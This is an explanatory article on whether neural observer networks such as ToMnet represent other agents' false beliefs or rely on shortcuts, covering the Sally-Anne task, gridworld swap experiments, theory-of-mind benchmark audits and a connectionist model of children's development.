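# Do neural models of other agents represent false beliefs, or use shortcuts?

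## False-belief tests and shortcuts in learned models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes for about half a century. Their best-known test is the false-belief task, in which the subject must predict what an agent with a false belief will do, say or think. More recently, researchers have given versions of this task to neural networks, and some networks pass. Researchers disagree about what passing shows. The network may attribute a belief to the agent, or it may use a simpler regularity that gives the same answers, such as how far from the agent a change took place.

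### The Sally-Anne story

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith published its most familiar version two years later. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box. Then Sally comes back. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, list the three questions that follow:

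- Belief: where will Sally look for her marble? (The basket.)
- Reality: where is the marble? (The box.)
- Memory: where was the marble at the beginning? (The basket.)

According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), children start to grasp false beliefs at around three or four, but the ability becomes fully stable only at five or six. Harder false-belief tests involve beliefs about another person's beliefs. For example, "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order question. Some tests for language models go up to the fourth order.

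The story uses a false belief because a true one would prove very little. If Anne leaves the marble in the basket, Sally will look there, and a child who predicts this may have thought about Sally's mind or may simply have pointed to where the marble is. If Anne moves the marble to the box, Sally still thinks it is in the basket, so the child's answer shows whether the child went by Sally's belief or the marble's actual location. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sketched this logic in 1978, in a comment on experiments with chimpanzees.

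A false-belief question can distinguish answers based on Sally's belief from answers based on where the marble is, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. The reality and memory questions check that the child has followed the story, and Mao and colleagues describe them as a guard against answers that are right by chance. But the belief and memory questions have the same answer. A subject that named the marble's first location whenever the question was about anything other than the present would get all three right without understanding that Sally has a mind. One remedy is a true-belief control, a matched item in which the agent knows of the change. If Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, she will look in the box, so the first location is now the wrong answer to the belief question.

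### Networks that predict another agent

The experiments on learned models replace the child in the doll experiments with an observer network, a neural network that takes in another agent's behaviour and predicts what that agent will do next. This other agent, called the observed agent, is often a neural network too. The main example in the dispute is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built at DeepMind and Google Brain and described in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018).

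An observer network of this kind takes the current scene and a record of how an agent behaved in some past episodes, and outputs a probability for each move the agent could make next. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the move the agent actually made, across many agents and scenes. The network has no hand-coded theory of how agents work. ToMnet has no access to the agent's rewards, policy or identity, and in the basic version of the experiment it isn't trained on labels of the agent's beliefs. It therefore learns to compute something about beliefs only if doing so improves its predictions of the agent's moves.

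The tests usually take place in a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coloured objects. The agent can form false beliefs about the board when it has partial observability, meaning that it sees only part of the board, called its field of view, at any moment.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used a board of 11 by 11 squares and an agent that sees only a 5-by-5 window centred on itself. On such a board, an agent might want a blue object that it has just passed in column 2 of the middle row, but have to touch a marker in column 8 of the same row first. When it reaches the marker, its window covers columns 6 to 10. If the blue object then swaps places with an orange one in column 11, the agent's input doesn't change, because both squares are outside the window. The agent turns left, towards column 2, although an agent that knew about the swap would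 turn right. If the marker is in column 4 instead, the window covers columns 2 to 6. The agent sees the blue object disappear and has no reason to go back for it, though it still doesn't know where the object went.

This is a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne story. Mao and colleagues match the two step by step: the preferred object corresponds to the marble, the trip to the marker to Sally's absence, and the sudden swap of locations to Anne moving the marble. The basic gridworld version includes only the story's belief question, in the form of predicting how the agent will move.

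A little notation shows where the difficulty lies. Write $s_t$ for the full state of the board at time $t$, $\omega(s_t)$ for the part inside the agent's field of view, and $h_t$ for the agent's memory of what it saw before. The agent chooses its move from

$$\pi(\cdot \mid \omega(s_t), h_t).$$

The observer network has to estimate those probabilities too, but its input is the whole of $s_t$ plus the agent's past behaviour. It therefore has more information about the board than the agent does, and the extra information is misleading. In the example, the blue object is in column 11 in $s_t$ but still in column 2 in $h_t$. To predict the left turn, the network must keep the object's real position from determining its prediction.

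The memory term $h_t$ matters because it lets an agent act on outdated information. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents that had a field of view but no memory. Such an agent can react only to what is in view, so it can't go back to an outdated location. In this literature, a gridworld agent's "belief" means roughly the stored information about the board that $h_t$ supplies, which guides action and can be wrong. Whether such an agent believes anything in the sense that Sally does is a separate question from the one in dispute, which is how the observer network gets from $s_t$ to the right prediction.

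### What a shortcut is

The standard account of how a learning system can be right for the wrong reason comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder or different test conditions. One of their examples has no computers in it. Rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision at best. It turned out that the rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the talent for colours disappeared. (The story is an anecdote: it reached one of the paper's co-authors by word of mouth in the early 1990s, and its teller confirmed it by email in 2019.)

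Their toy example with a neural network is more useful here because every part of it can be inspected. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned to use location rather than shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, and nothing in the training data favoured shape over location or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller.

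A high score can't show which rule a network has learned, because two rules that give the same answer on every test item get the same score, however different they are inside. More items of the same kind don't help. Only items on which the rules disagree can show which one the network uses, and a test drawn from the same source as the training data may contain none.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited eight collections of theory-of-mind problems, most of them written stories, for shortcuts. They had a language model propose simple rules from a small sample, turned each proposal into a fixed procedure, and scored it on held-out items. A rule counted as a plausible shortcut if it beat the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. Four of the eight collections failed the audit. The worst was Hi-ToM,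 whose questions run up to the fourth order ("Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks that Jack thinks..."). A rule that gives the object's location at the moment the outermost agent in the question left the scene was right 95% of the time overall and 99% of the time on third- and fourth-order questions. A model with a near-perfect score on Hi-ToM might therefore be tracking each nested belief or applying this rule, and the audit can't determine which.

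The word "shortcut" is ambiguous. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a rule that breaks when conditions change. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a way of getting a high score without the process that the researchers intended. The same rules usually meet both definitions, but a rule that makes no reference to belief and still predicts correctly in every situation anyone can construct would meet only the second. From here on, "shortcut" has the second sense and means a decision rule that succeeds on the usual test items without the process the test was meant to measure. The main way to detect one is to change the conditions and see whether it fails.

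Four rules or cues come up again and again as possible stand-ins for belief:

- The distance rule is to ignore changes that happen far from the observed agent.
- A visibility cue is any feature that marks whether the agent could see a change, used directly to choose the answer.
- A recency cue is the order in which locations occurred or were mentioned, used directly to choose the answer (for instance, "pick the earlier of the two").
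- The last-seen rule is to predict that an agent will go to the place where it last saw the object.

In the ordinary Sally-Anne story, all of these strategies can produce the answer "basket". Anne moves the marble while Sally is far away and out of sight, the basket comes before the box, and the basket is where Sally last saw the marble. On the board described above, the distance rule with a limit of two squares works nearly as well as knowing what the agent saw, because a 5-by-5 window extends two squares from its center.

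A shortcut based on distance needs only two positions on the current board. The last-seen rule, which predicts that an agent will look for an object where it last saw it, needs a history of what that agent saw and when. That history is already a good part of what a representation of belief should contain. Psychologists have long debated whether infants who seem to understand false beliefs are following this same rule. The rule can make wrong predictions when people learn things by means other than looking. If a friend phones Sally and tells her the marble is now in the box, she will go to the box, although she last saw the marble in the basket.

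### Three positions and where they part

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that ToMnet learned, only by observing competent agents, that agents act on their own view of the world even when it is mistaken. Aru and colleagues argue that training only rewards a good score, so a network may pass a simulated false-belief test by using positions and distances, though they acknowledge that they have not shown any network to work this way. A third position, which borrows from research on infants, is that a network may keep a record of where a particular agent last encountered an object. This record would guide prediction and go out of date much as a belief does, but the network could keep it without having anything as general as a concept of belief.

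Much of the disagreement is about test conditions. If distance, visibility and order all predict the same answer as belief, a model could pass either by representing beliefs or by using a shortcut. Only test items for which they predict different answers could change anyone's mind. Gridworlds are well suited to building such items because an experimenter can put any object on any square.

The debate about language models relies more on altered stories. Shapira and colleagues changed a detail in false-belief stories that should change the answer, such as making the container transparent or having someone trustworthy tell the character the truth. A model that still predicts a false belief has missed the reason for the belief. It is less clear how much we can infer from one such failure about the model's other successes.

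Training a network on false-belief tasks can greatly improve its performance on them, but the network may only have learned how to do the tasks, rather than how to represent beliefs better. Zhong and colleagues compare training on datasets with and without known shortcuts, and check whether the gains carry over to problems from other sources.

Aru and colleagues think the main effort should go into studying what happens inside the network. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a variable such as the agent's belief from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activity that is supposed to carry the belief and see whether the predicted move changes with it.

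## What ToMnet did in the gridworld Sally-Anne test

Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. In their paper, they apply it to increasingly complex agents, from ones that move at random to ones that pursue a goal with limited sight and a memory. The gridworld Sally-Anne test comes towards the end. The observer network's core design stays the same throughout and has no component built specially for false beliefs. The researchers did not systematically tune its settings.

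### The three parts of the network

ToMnet consists of a character net, a mental net and a prediction net, which the researchers trained together as one network.

The character net takes in an agent's past episodes. Each episode is a sequence of boards, together with the move the agent made on each board. In the false-belief experiments, the character net turns every episode into a list of eight numbers and then adds the lists up:

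$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the record of past episode $j$, $N_{\text{past}}$ is the number of past episodes, and $f_\theta$ is the function that the character net learns. The sum is the character embedding, which can hold whatever stays the same about an agent across episodes, such as which object it prefers.

The mental net takes in every step of the current episode before the one that ToMnet has to predict. Its output, the mental embedding, consists of 32 maps of the board, each with a value for each of the 121 squares. The embedding could hold information such as "the blue object was here a few steps ago", although the design doesn't force the network to store it. At the first step of an episode, the mental net has no earlier steps to take in, so the embedding is all zeros.

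The prediction net receives both embeddings and the current board. In the false-belief test, these inputs conflict. The current board gives the prediction net the objects' new positions directly, while their old positions appear only in the earlier steps that the mental net has processed.

The prediction net has three outputs:

- a probability for each of the agent's five possible next actions (up, down, left, right or stay);
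- for each object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode;
- a map of the agent's discounted future positions, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a successor representation.

The map shows where the agent will spend the rest of the episode, with early visits counting for more than late ones. Suppose the agent stands on squares $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$ from now until the episode ends. The true value of the map at a square $q$ is then

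$$\frac{\sum_{k:\, p_k = q} \gamma^k}{\sum_{k=0}^{n} \gamma^k}.$$

The top line adds up the weights of the steps that the agent spends on $q$, and the bottom line scales the map so that its values add up to 1. A higher discount factor $\gamma$ gives more weight to later steps. ToMnet predicts three maps, with $\gamma$ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before, so the map mostly describes the next few moves. At 0.99, a visit 50 steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

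### How the researchers trained it

For each training example, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the character net some past episodes of one agent, cut another of that agent's episodes at a random moment, and asked ToMnet to predict what came next. The training loss is a penalty for assigning a low probability to what actually happened. For the next action it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\log \hat{\pi}(a_t \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}),$$

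where $a_t$ is the action the agent took, $x_t$ is the current board and $\hat{\pi}$ is ToMnet's predicted probability. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the true action a probability of 0.8 would incur a loss of 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 would incur a loss of 2.30. A network that spread its probability evenly over the five actions would always score 1.61.

The losses for the other two outputs work on the same principle, and all the components have equal weight. None of them refers to what the agent has seen or believes.

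Training took two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's point that an infant who needed this many examples would have to see about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months. His comparison concerned ToMnet's ability to infer goals, but the false-belief experiments used the same number of batches.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions of ToMnet without the character net, without the mental net, and without either, to find out how much each contributes. They also shuffled the embeddings within a batch in the trained networks, so that ToMnet had to predict one agent's behaviour with an embedding computed from another's. The table gives the losses on agents outside the training set, where lower is better.

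| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| With both, mental embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| With both, all embeddings shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

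These figures come from an earlier experiment in the paper, which did not include the false-belief test. ToMnet had to predict the behavior of a mixture of three kinds of agent: blind agents, agents with a 5-by-5 window but no memory, and agents with both a window and a memory. There were 120 agents for training and another 120 for testing.

The full network did best on every output. Its action loss on new agents was 0.73, which corresponds to a probability of about 48% (a geometric mean) for the action the agent took, compared with about 33% for the prediction net alone. Its action loss on the training agents was almost the same, at 0.72. The version with only a mental net generalised less well, with an action loss of 0.83 on the training agents and 0.98 on new ones.

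Shuffling the mental embeddings raised the action loss from 0.73 to 1.20, slightly worse than having no embeddings. So the trained network does rely on the mental net's information about the current episode, but this need not be information about beliefs. A blind agent keeps walking until it hits a wall and then turns, so the network could predict its next move well from its recent direction of travel, without representing where the agent believes anything is.

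### The agents and their mazes

The 11-by-11 mazes for the false-belief test had up to six randomly placed walls. Each contained four coloured objects and a subgoal, a marker that the agent had to touch first. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and another 1 for consuming its preferred object. Consuming any other coloured object earned nothing and ended the episode. Each move carried a penalty of 0.005 and each bump into a wall a penalty of 0.05, which favoured short routes. If the agent consumed no object, the episode ended after 51 steps.

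When an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that a swap event would randomly rearrange the four coloured objects. Swap events also occurred while the agents were learning, so they learned to look elsewhere if they went back for their object and didn't find it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained each agent for over 100 million steps by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In the first false-belief experiments, all the agents had a 5-by-5 window and a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. This state is the memory $h_t$ defined earlier, and it resets at the start of every episode.

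The researchers trained 33 networks for each type of agent, starting each from different random weights. They kept the 20 of each type that earned the most reward and split these at random into ten for training ToMnet and ten for testing it. They then made four agents from each network by relabelling the colours in its input, so that a network that had learned to seek blue objects would seek pink ones instead, giving 40 training agents and 40 held-out agents per type. The held-out agents came from the same training procedure as the training agents and faced the same kind of maze.

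ToMnet received four past episodes of each agent. Its input showed the whole maze, with one layer for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent. The agents' own input had a further layer that marked the squares they could not currently see. ToMnet's input did not include this layer or the size of an agent's window, so it could infer the size only from how agents behaved.

ToMnet's task is easier because it sees the whole gridworld and never has to work out what happened somewhere it could not see. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen et al.) calls the swap test somewhat simple and introduces a harder environment with several rooms, where the observer sees only the room the agent is in. A version of ToMnet trained there as a baseline predicted the agent's preferred object less accurately than the paper's own network, which can look up particular moments in past episodes.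 The paper attributes this to ToMnet compressing an agent's whole history into one short embedding.

### The hand-built test

Rabinowitz and colleagues first tested ToMnet on scenes that they had constructed themselves. The test went as follows:

1. ToMnet received past episodes in which the agent's behaviour showed that it preferred the blue object.
2. In the new episode, the agent could see the blue object at first. The researchers then forced it along a fixed path to the subgoal, away from the object.
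3. When the agent reached the subgoal, the blue object either stayed where it was or moved in a swap event. Everything up to that moment was the same in both versions.
4. The researchers read off the agent's own probability of turning back towards the place where it had seen the blue object, once with the swap and once without it.
5. They gave ToMnet the same two versions and read off its prediction of that probability.

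The researchers repeated the swap test with paths of different lengths. With a short path, the blue object's original square was still inside the agent's window when the swap happened. With a long path, the square was outside the window, so the agent could not know about the swap. Distance and visibility therefore changed together, and ToMnet could have based its predictions on distance rather than on what the agent could see.

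Their measure was the relative drop in the probability of turning back (left, in these scenes):

$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(a_L \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(a_L \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(a_L \mid \text{no swap})} \times 100\%$$

A drop of 100% means that the swap removed any chance of turning back. A drop of 0% means that it made no difference.

As an invented example, suppose an agent turns left with a probability of 0.80 when there is no swap. After a swap two squares away, which the agent can see, the probability falls to 0.20, a drop of 75% (0.60 out of 0.80). After a swap six squares away, the probability is still 0.80, so the drop is 0%. ToMnet predicts a left turn with a probability of 0.70 without a swap, 0.21 after the near swap and 0.63 after the far one, so its predicted drops are 70% and 10%. These are close to the agent's actual drops, even though ToMnet's no-swap probability is off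 by ten percentage points. The measure divides each drop by the corresponding no-swap probability, so it shows how much a swap matters but not whether ToMnet's probabilities are accurate overall.

As expected, the real agents became much less likely to turn back when the swap happened within two squares, inside the 5-by-5 window, and didn't change their behaviour when it happened further away. ToMnet also predicted a large drop in the probability of turning back after near swaps and little change after distant ones. Its input always included the blue object's new position, but after a distant swap it still predicted that the agent would go back to the old position.

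The two versions of each scene were identical until the swap, so any difference between ToMnet's predictions must come from the new positions of the objects. However, the comparison covers only one kind of scene, in which the researchers rather than the agent chose the path.

### Swaps in ordinary mazes

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a second test on randomly generated mazes to check that the result did not depend on the scenes they had designed. They let the agents walk freely to the subgoal and kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way. At the subgoal, they made two copies of each episode, one with a swap event and one without, and compared the agent's action probabilities between them. They then compared ToMnet's predictions in the same way.

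In a random maze, there is no single action that always counts as turning back. The researchers therefore needed a measure of how much a whole set of probabilities changes, and they chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the set of action probabilities without the swap, $Q$ the set with it, and $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ their average, the divergence is

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a Q(a) \log \frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}.$$

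The divergence is zero if the swap changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its maximum is about 0.69, reached when $P$ and $Q$ have no action in common. If a swap turned an 80% chance of going left and a 20% chance of going right into the reverse, the divergence would be about 0.19. The researchers preferred it to the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can become very large when an outcome has almost no probability in one of the two sets. That happened often with the maps of future positions, where most squares have values close to zero.

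The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. If an agent saw a swap and turned right, a prediction that it would turn up could produce the same divergence. The hand-built test partly makes up for this limitation because it follows one particular action. The limitation matters less for distant swaps, which should hardly change the agent's next move.

These agents could see two squares in each direction. Their next moves often changed after a swap within that range and did not change after a swap outside it. ToMnet's predictions were also more sensitive to near swaps than to distant ones, but the predicted effect faded gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of the agents' view. ToMnet still predicted some change in an agent's next move for swaps some way outside that view. It had learned roughly how far these agents could see, but not the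 exact limit.

A swap the agent didn't see has no effect on its next move, but it does affect the agent's later path, because the agent eventually discovers that its object is gone and goes looking for it. The maps of future positions show that ToMnet predicted this corrective behaviour too. After a distant swap, its next-action prediction barely changed, but its predictions of the later path changed much more, so it had not simply discarded the information about distant objects.

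Even the agents' own behaviour doesn't reliably show what they saw. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe an agent with a 5-by-5 window whose preferred blue object suddenly appeared above it. Its probability of moving up rose only a little on the next step and corrected fully one step later. They noticed that agents with larger windows were often slow in this way. An agent whose next move doesn't change may therefore have missed the swap or may not have reacted yet, and ToMnet had to predict the move in either case.

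### Agents with different fields of view

In the experiments so far, every agent had the same field of view, so ToMnet could learn roughly how far one agent saw and apply that to all of them. The researchers next trained ToMnet on a mixture of agents with different fields of view. An agent with a 3-by-3 window sees only the squares next to it, while one with a 9-by-9 window sees four squares in each direction. If a swap happens three squares away, only the second agent can see it, so the correct predictions for the two agents could differ.

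ToMnet still did not receive the window size, so its only evidence was the agent's behavior in past episodes. Its predictions nevertheless differed in the right way between agents with small and large windows. The pattern of near and distant swaps was also more pronounced than in the experiment with a single window size.

Surprisingly, the agents with 3-by-3 windows reacted much more strongly to swaps on adjacent squares than the agents with 9-by-9 windows did, and those with windows in between fell in the middle. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest a reason, which they did not test systematically. An agent with a large window can take a step or two and still see the swapped objects. An agent with a 3-by-3 window may lose sight of them after a single step, so it has more to gain from reacting at once.

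### Training without swap events

ToMnet's training episodes included swap events in one in ten visits to the subgoal, so it could have learned from these examples how agents respond to near and distant swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes without swap events, then tested it with swaps in random mazes.

The curves were qualitatively the same as before. This result surprised the researchers most, and their argument that a network can learn about false beliefs just by observing competent agents relies heavily on it. They judged the similarity from the shape of the curves and did not quantify the difference. The change applied only to ToMnet's training. The agents had encountered swap events during their own training, so they had already learned to search for a missing object.

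ToMnet-N, a later open-source successor to ToMnet, was again trained on false-belief scenarios, which made up about 10% of its training data. It had no mental net. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin, who built it, described it in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin say that it accurately predicted the agents' paths in their version of the Sally-Anne test, but they give no figures, so the two sets of results can't be compared in detail.

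### Predicting what agents report about the board

The basic ToMnet predicts only behaviour. If an agent has a false belief about an object it never goes to fetch, its behaviour may not reveal the belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore added a fourth output for the agents' beliefs, and they needed examples of beliefs to train it.

They got these examples from the agents. Each agent had an extra output that reported where the subgoal and the four coloured objects were. For each of these, it gave a probability for each of the 121 squares and one for the object no longer being there. The agents learned to produce these reports by comparing them with the objects' true positions, so the reports are accurate on the whole but can still be wrong in a particular case. Swaps follow only one in ten visits to the subgoal, so an agent that has seen no change should still give the old square a probability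 of about 90% or more, and this report is false if a swap has happened out of its sight.

An agent uses the same memory to compute its report and its next move separately, so changing the report would not change the move. The report can therefore reveal information the agent has stored, even though it plays no part in the agent's decision.

ToMnet learned to predict the reports from the agents' behaviour. The reports served as the correct answers during training, and they were never part of ToMnet's input. For this output the loss was

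$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = -\sum_k \sum_s b_k(s) \log \hat{b}_k(s),$$

where $b_k(s)$ is the probability that the agent's report gives to object $k$ being at $s$, and $\hat{b}_k(s)$ is ToMnet's prediction of it. The loss is smallest when ToMnet reproduces the report, including its mistakes. Predicting the true position would be penalised whenever the agent had it wrong.

The results resembled those for behaviour. ToMnet predicted that the agent's report would change when a swap happened inside the agent's window and stay much the same when it happened outside, though the predictions again shifted gradually around the window's edge. It also correctly predicted that agents with 9-by-9 windows would update their reports after more distant swaps than agents with smaller windows would.

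In another version, the researchers limited how much information the embeddings could carry, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The character embedding then used two dimensions for the agent's field of view and three others for its preferred object. Blind agents and agents with 3-by-3 windows were easy to tell apart, but those with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 windows overlapped, perhaps because they had behaved so similarly or because separating them would not have improved the predictions much. Uncertainty about the window could blur ToMnet's boundaries for a mixed population, but it can't fully explain the blur, because the boundary was already soft when every agent had a 5-by-5 window.

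Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this way of predicting beliefs would work outside a gridworld. It needs other agents' belief reports as training labels, which an observer in the real world would rarely have. It also predicts the agent's beliefs about every object at once, and a richer environment would contain too many things for that.

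## The view that learned predictors come to represent false beliefs

To predict an agent that acts on outdated information, an observer network has to distinguish the actual state of the world from the agent's information about it. People who hold that learned predictors represent false beliefs think a network will learn this distinction just from being trained to predict agents that see only part of their world, without anyone programming it in or labelling the agents' beliefs.

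The view is still current. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a paper about AI systems that cooperate with unfamiliar partners, cites ToMnet as an example of a network that infers false beliefs. The paper's own network instead predicts a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked, because the game can supply labels for intentions.

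### From prediction to belief

Rabinowitz and colleagues don't set out their argument as a list, but it has roughly this form:

1. The observer network receives the whole board, while the agent receives only what is in its field of view and what its memory has kept.
2. The agent acts on what it has received. If the board changes out of its sight, its next move stays the same, even though its information is now wrong.
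3. To predict the agent accurately both when it sees a change and when it doesn't, a network must separate the information in its own input from the information the agent could have.
4. ToMnet predicts the agent accurately in both cases, and nobody built a model of the agent's eyesight into it.
5. ToMnet has therefore learned, implicitly, that agents act on their own representation of the world, even when it is mistaken.

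Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the observer's fuller view makes the task different from ordinary imitation learning, in which a network copies a teacher. Here the agent being imitated may have less information about the board than the observer, so the observer has to allow for this.

The swap tests support the claims about how the agents act and how well ToMnet predicts them, although the blurred edge in its predictions means they are only approximately accurate. ToMnet made different predictions for agents with small and large windows, so it hadn't learned one fixed distance for all agents. It also can't have memorised how agents respond to swaps, because the result held when it was trained without them.

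The claim that accurate prediction requires separating the two kinds of information rests on reasoning. In ToMnet's input, a swap two squares from the agent and a swap six squares away are the same kind of change, since both suddenly move the blue object. To change its prediction in one case but not the other, the network must somehow mark which changes the agent could have seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this an implicit grasp of what different agents can see. Critics can accept that the network marks this difference and still think the marker is much simpler than a belief.

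Two of the paper's earlier experiments make it more plausible that a network trained only to predict would pick up hidden facts about an agent. In one, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, which the researchers drew at random from a known distribution (a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$). For this problem, probability theory gives the best possible prediction. If an observer has watched an agent act $N$ times and seen action $a$ on $n_a$ of them, it should expect $a$ next with probability

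$$\frac{\alpha + n_a}{5\alpha + N}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.01, each agent nearly always repeats one action, so after seeing a single move up, the observer should assign a probability of about 96% to another. When $\alpha$ is 3, agents vary their actions much more, and the correct probability is only 25%. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities without being given the formula. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since other work had already shown that neural networks can learn this kind of inference.

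The other experiment did surprise them. They were studying agents that could see but had no memory, using a version of ToMnet whose embeddings could hold only limited information. The embeddings fell into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. Comparing ToMnet's predictions for each group showed that one followed the maze walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A habit like this is easier for the network to detect than a belief, because it lasts for an agent's whole life and shows repeatedly in its moves. A false belief can appear in the middle of an episode, and it contradicts the board the network is given.

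The argument also depends on what counts as understanding another agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues judge a model of an agent by how useful it is for tasks such as prediction and planning. Citing Dennett, they note that people don't understand each other by modelling each other's neurons. They call ToMnet's weights, which store what its training agents have in common, a "general theory of mind", and the embeddings it computes for a particular agent an "agent-specific theory of mind". By their standard of usefulness, good predictions are strong evidence that a predictor represents false beliefs. Someone who thinks a theory of mind requires a particular kind of internal process would also need evidence of that process.

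Rabinowitz and colleagues call the network's architecture "very straightforward" and say the result doesn't come from any special feature of it. They think observing competent agents whose sight was limited was enough to produce the result. They acknowledge that they worked only in gridworlds and never limited what the observer itself could see.

### A network small enough to take apart

*A constructivist connectionist model of transitions on false-belief tasks* (Berthiaume, Shultz and Onishi, 2013) described a much simpler network than ToMnet, five years earlier, to explain how children come to pass false-belief tasks. If ToMnet's design isn't special, a simpler network like this one might learn something similar, and researchers could check exactly what it had learned.

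Children go through two changes. Until about three years and eight months, they typically predict that Sally will look where the marble really is, as if she knew everything they know. Berthiaume and colleagues call this an omniscient prediction. Older children predict that she will look where she left it. The second change comes after the age of four, when children also begin to succeed at stories in which the character wants to avoid something. In one of these, Sally doesn't want to put a fish in the box with a sick kitten, and the kitten moves to another box while she is away. Four-year-olds who pass the ordinary task generally do no better than chance when asked where she will put the fish.

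The network has nine input units. Four mark where an object starts, four mark where it ends up, and the ninth is 1 if the agent is watching and 0 if it isn't. Each of the four output units shows how strongly the network predicts that the agent will search in one of the four places. If the object moves from the green box to the yellow one while the agent isn't watching, the network should predict that the agent will search the green box.

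Four starting places, four end places and two values for the watching unit give 32 input patterns. Berthiaume and colleagues included the 16 watched patterns twice, reasoning that people's beliefs about where things are tend to be true, which brought the total to 48. They paired each pattern with 21 searches, giving 1,008 training examples. In each set of 21, the agent searched 18 times in the correct place and once in each of the three wrong places, because real people sometimes forget or get distracted. A fully trained network should therefore give the correct place a value of about 0.86 and each of the others about 0.05.

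In this set-up, a "false-belief pattern" is any pattern in which the agent isn't watching. In four of the 16, the object ends where it started, so the agent's belief is true.

The network starts training with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. It has no hidden units, which sit between input and output and let a network respond to combinations of inputs. Whenever the error stops falling, the training procedure (sibling-descendant cascade correlation) adds a hidden unit and training continues. The researchers can therefore test the same network before and after each addition.

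Their tests used only the green and yellow boxes and followed a 2005 experiment by Onishi and the psychologist Renée Baillargeon, in which 15-month-old infants looked longer when an agent searched somewhere that didn't fit her belief. The network's equivalent of looking time is its error, the average squared difference between its two outputs and the actual search. If its outputs are 0.857 for green and 0.048 for yellow, a search in green gives an error of 0.011 and a search in yellow an error of 0.820. The search with the lower error is treated as the network's prediction.

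Berthiaume and colleagues trained 56 networks only on approach, in which the agent wants the object, and another 112 on both approach and avoidance. In the second group, the input marked an object to avoid with −1 instead of 1. The table shows the average errors in false-belief tests.

| Training | Hidden units | Task | Error for search at the object's real place | Error for search at the empty place | Result |
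|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach only | 0 | Approach | 0.13 | 0.42 | Fails |
| Approach only | 1 | Approach | 0.40 | 0.26 | Passes |
| Both | 0 | Approach | 0.14 | 0.41 | Fails |
| Both | 0 | Avoidance | 0.46 | 0.36 | Fails |
| Both | 3 | Approach | 0.41 | 0.19 | Passes |
| Both | 3 | Avoidance | 0.36 | 0.39 | No reliable difference |
| Both | 6 | Approach | 0.61 | 0.07 | Passes |
| Both | 6 | Avoidance | 0.31 | 0.38 | Passes |

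In the approach task, the agent should search the place where it last saw the object, which is now empty. In the avoidance task, it should stay away from that place and so end up at the object's real location. On average, the networks went through both changes in the same order as children. No network trained on approach alone got every pattern right with a single hidden unit, but all of them did by the end of training, when they had about seven hidden units on average.

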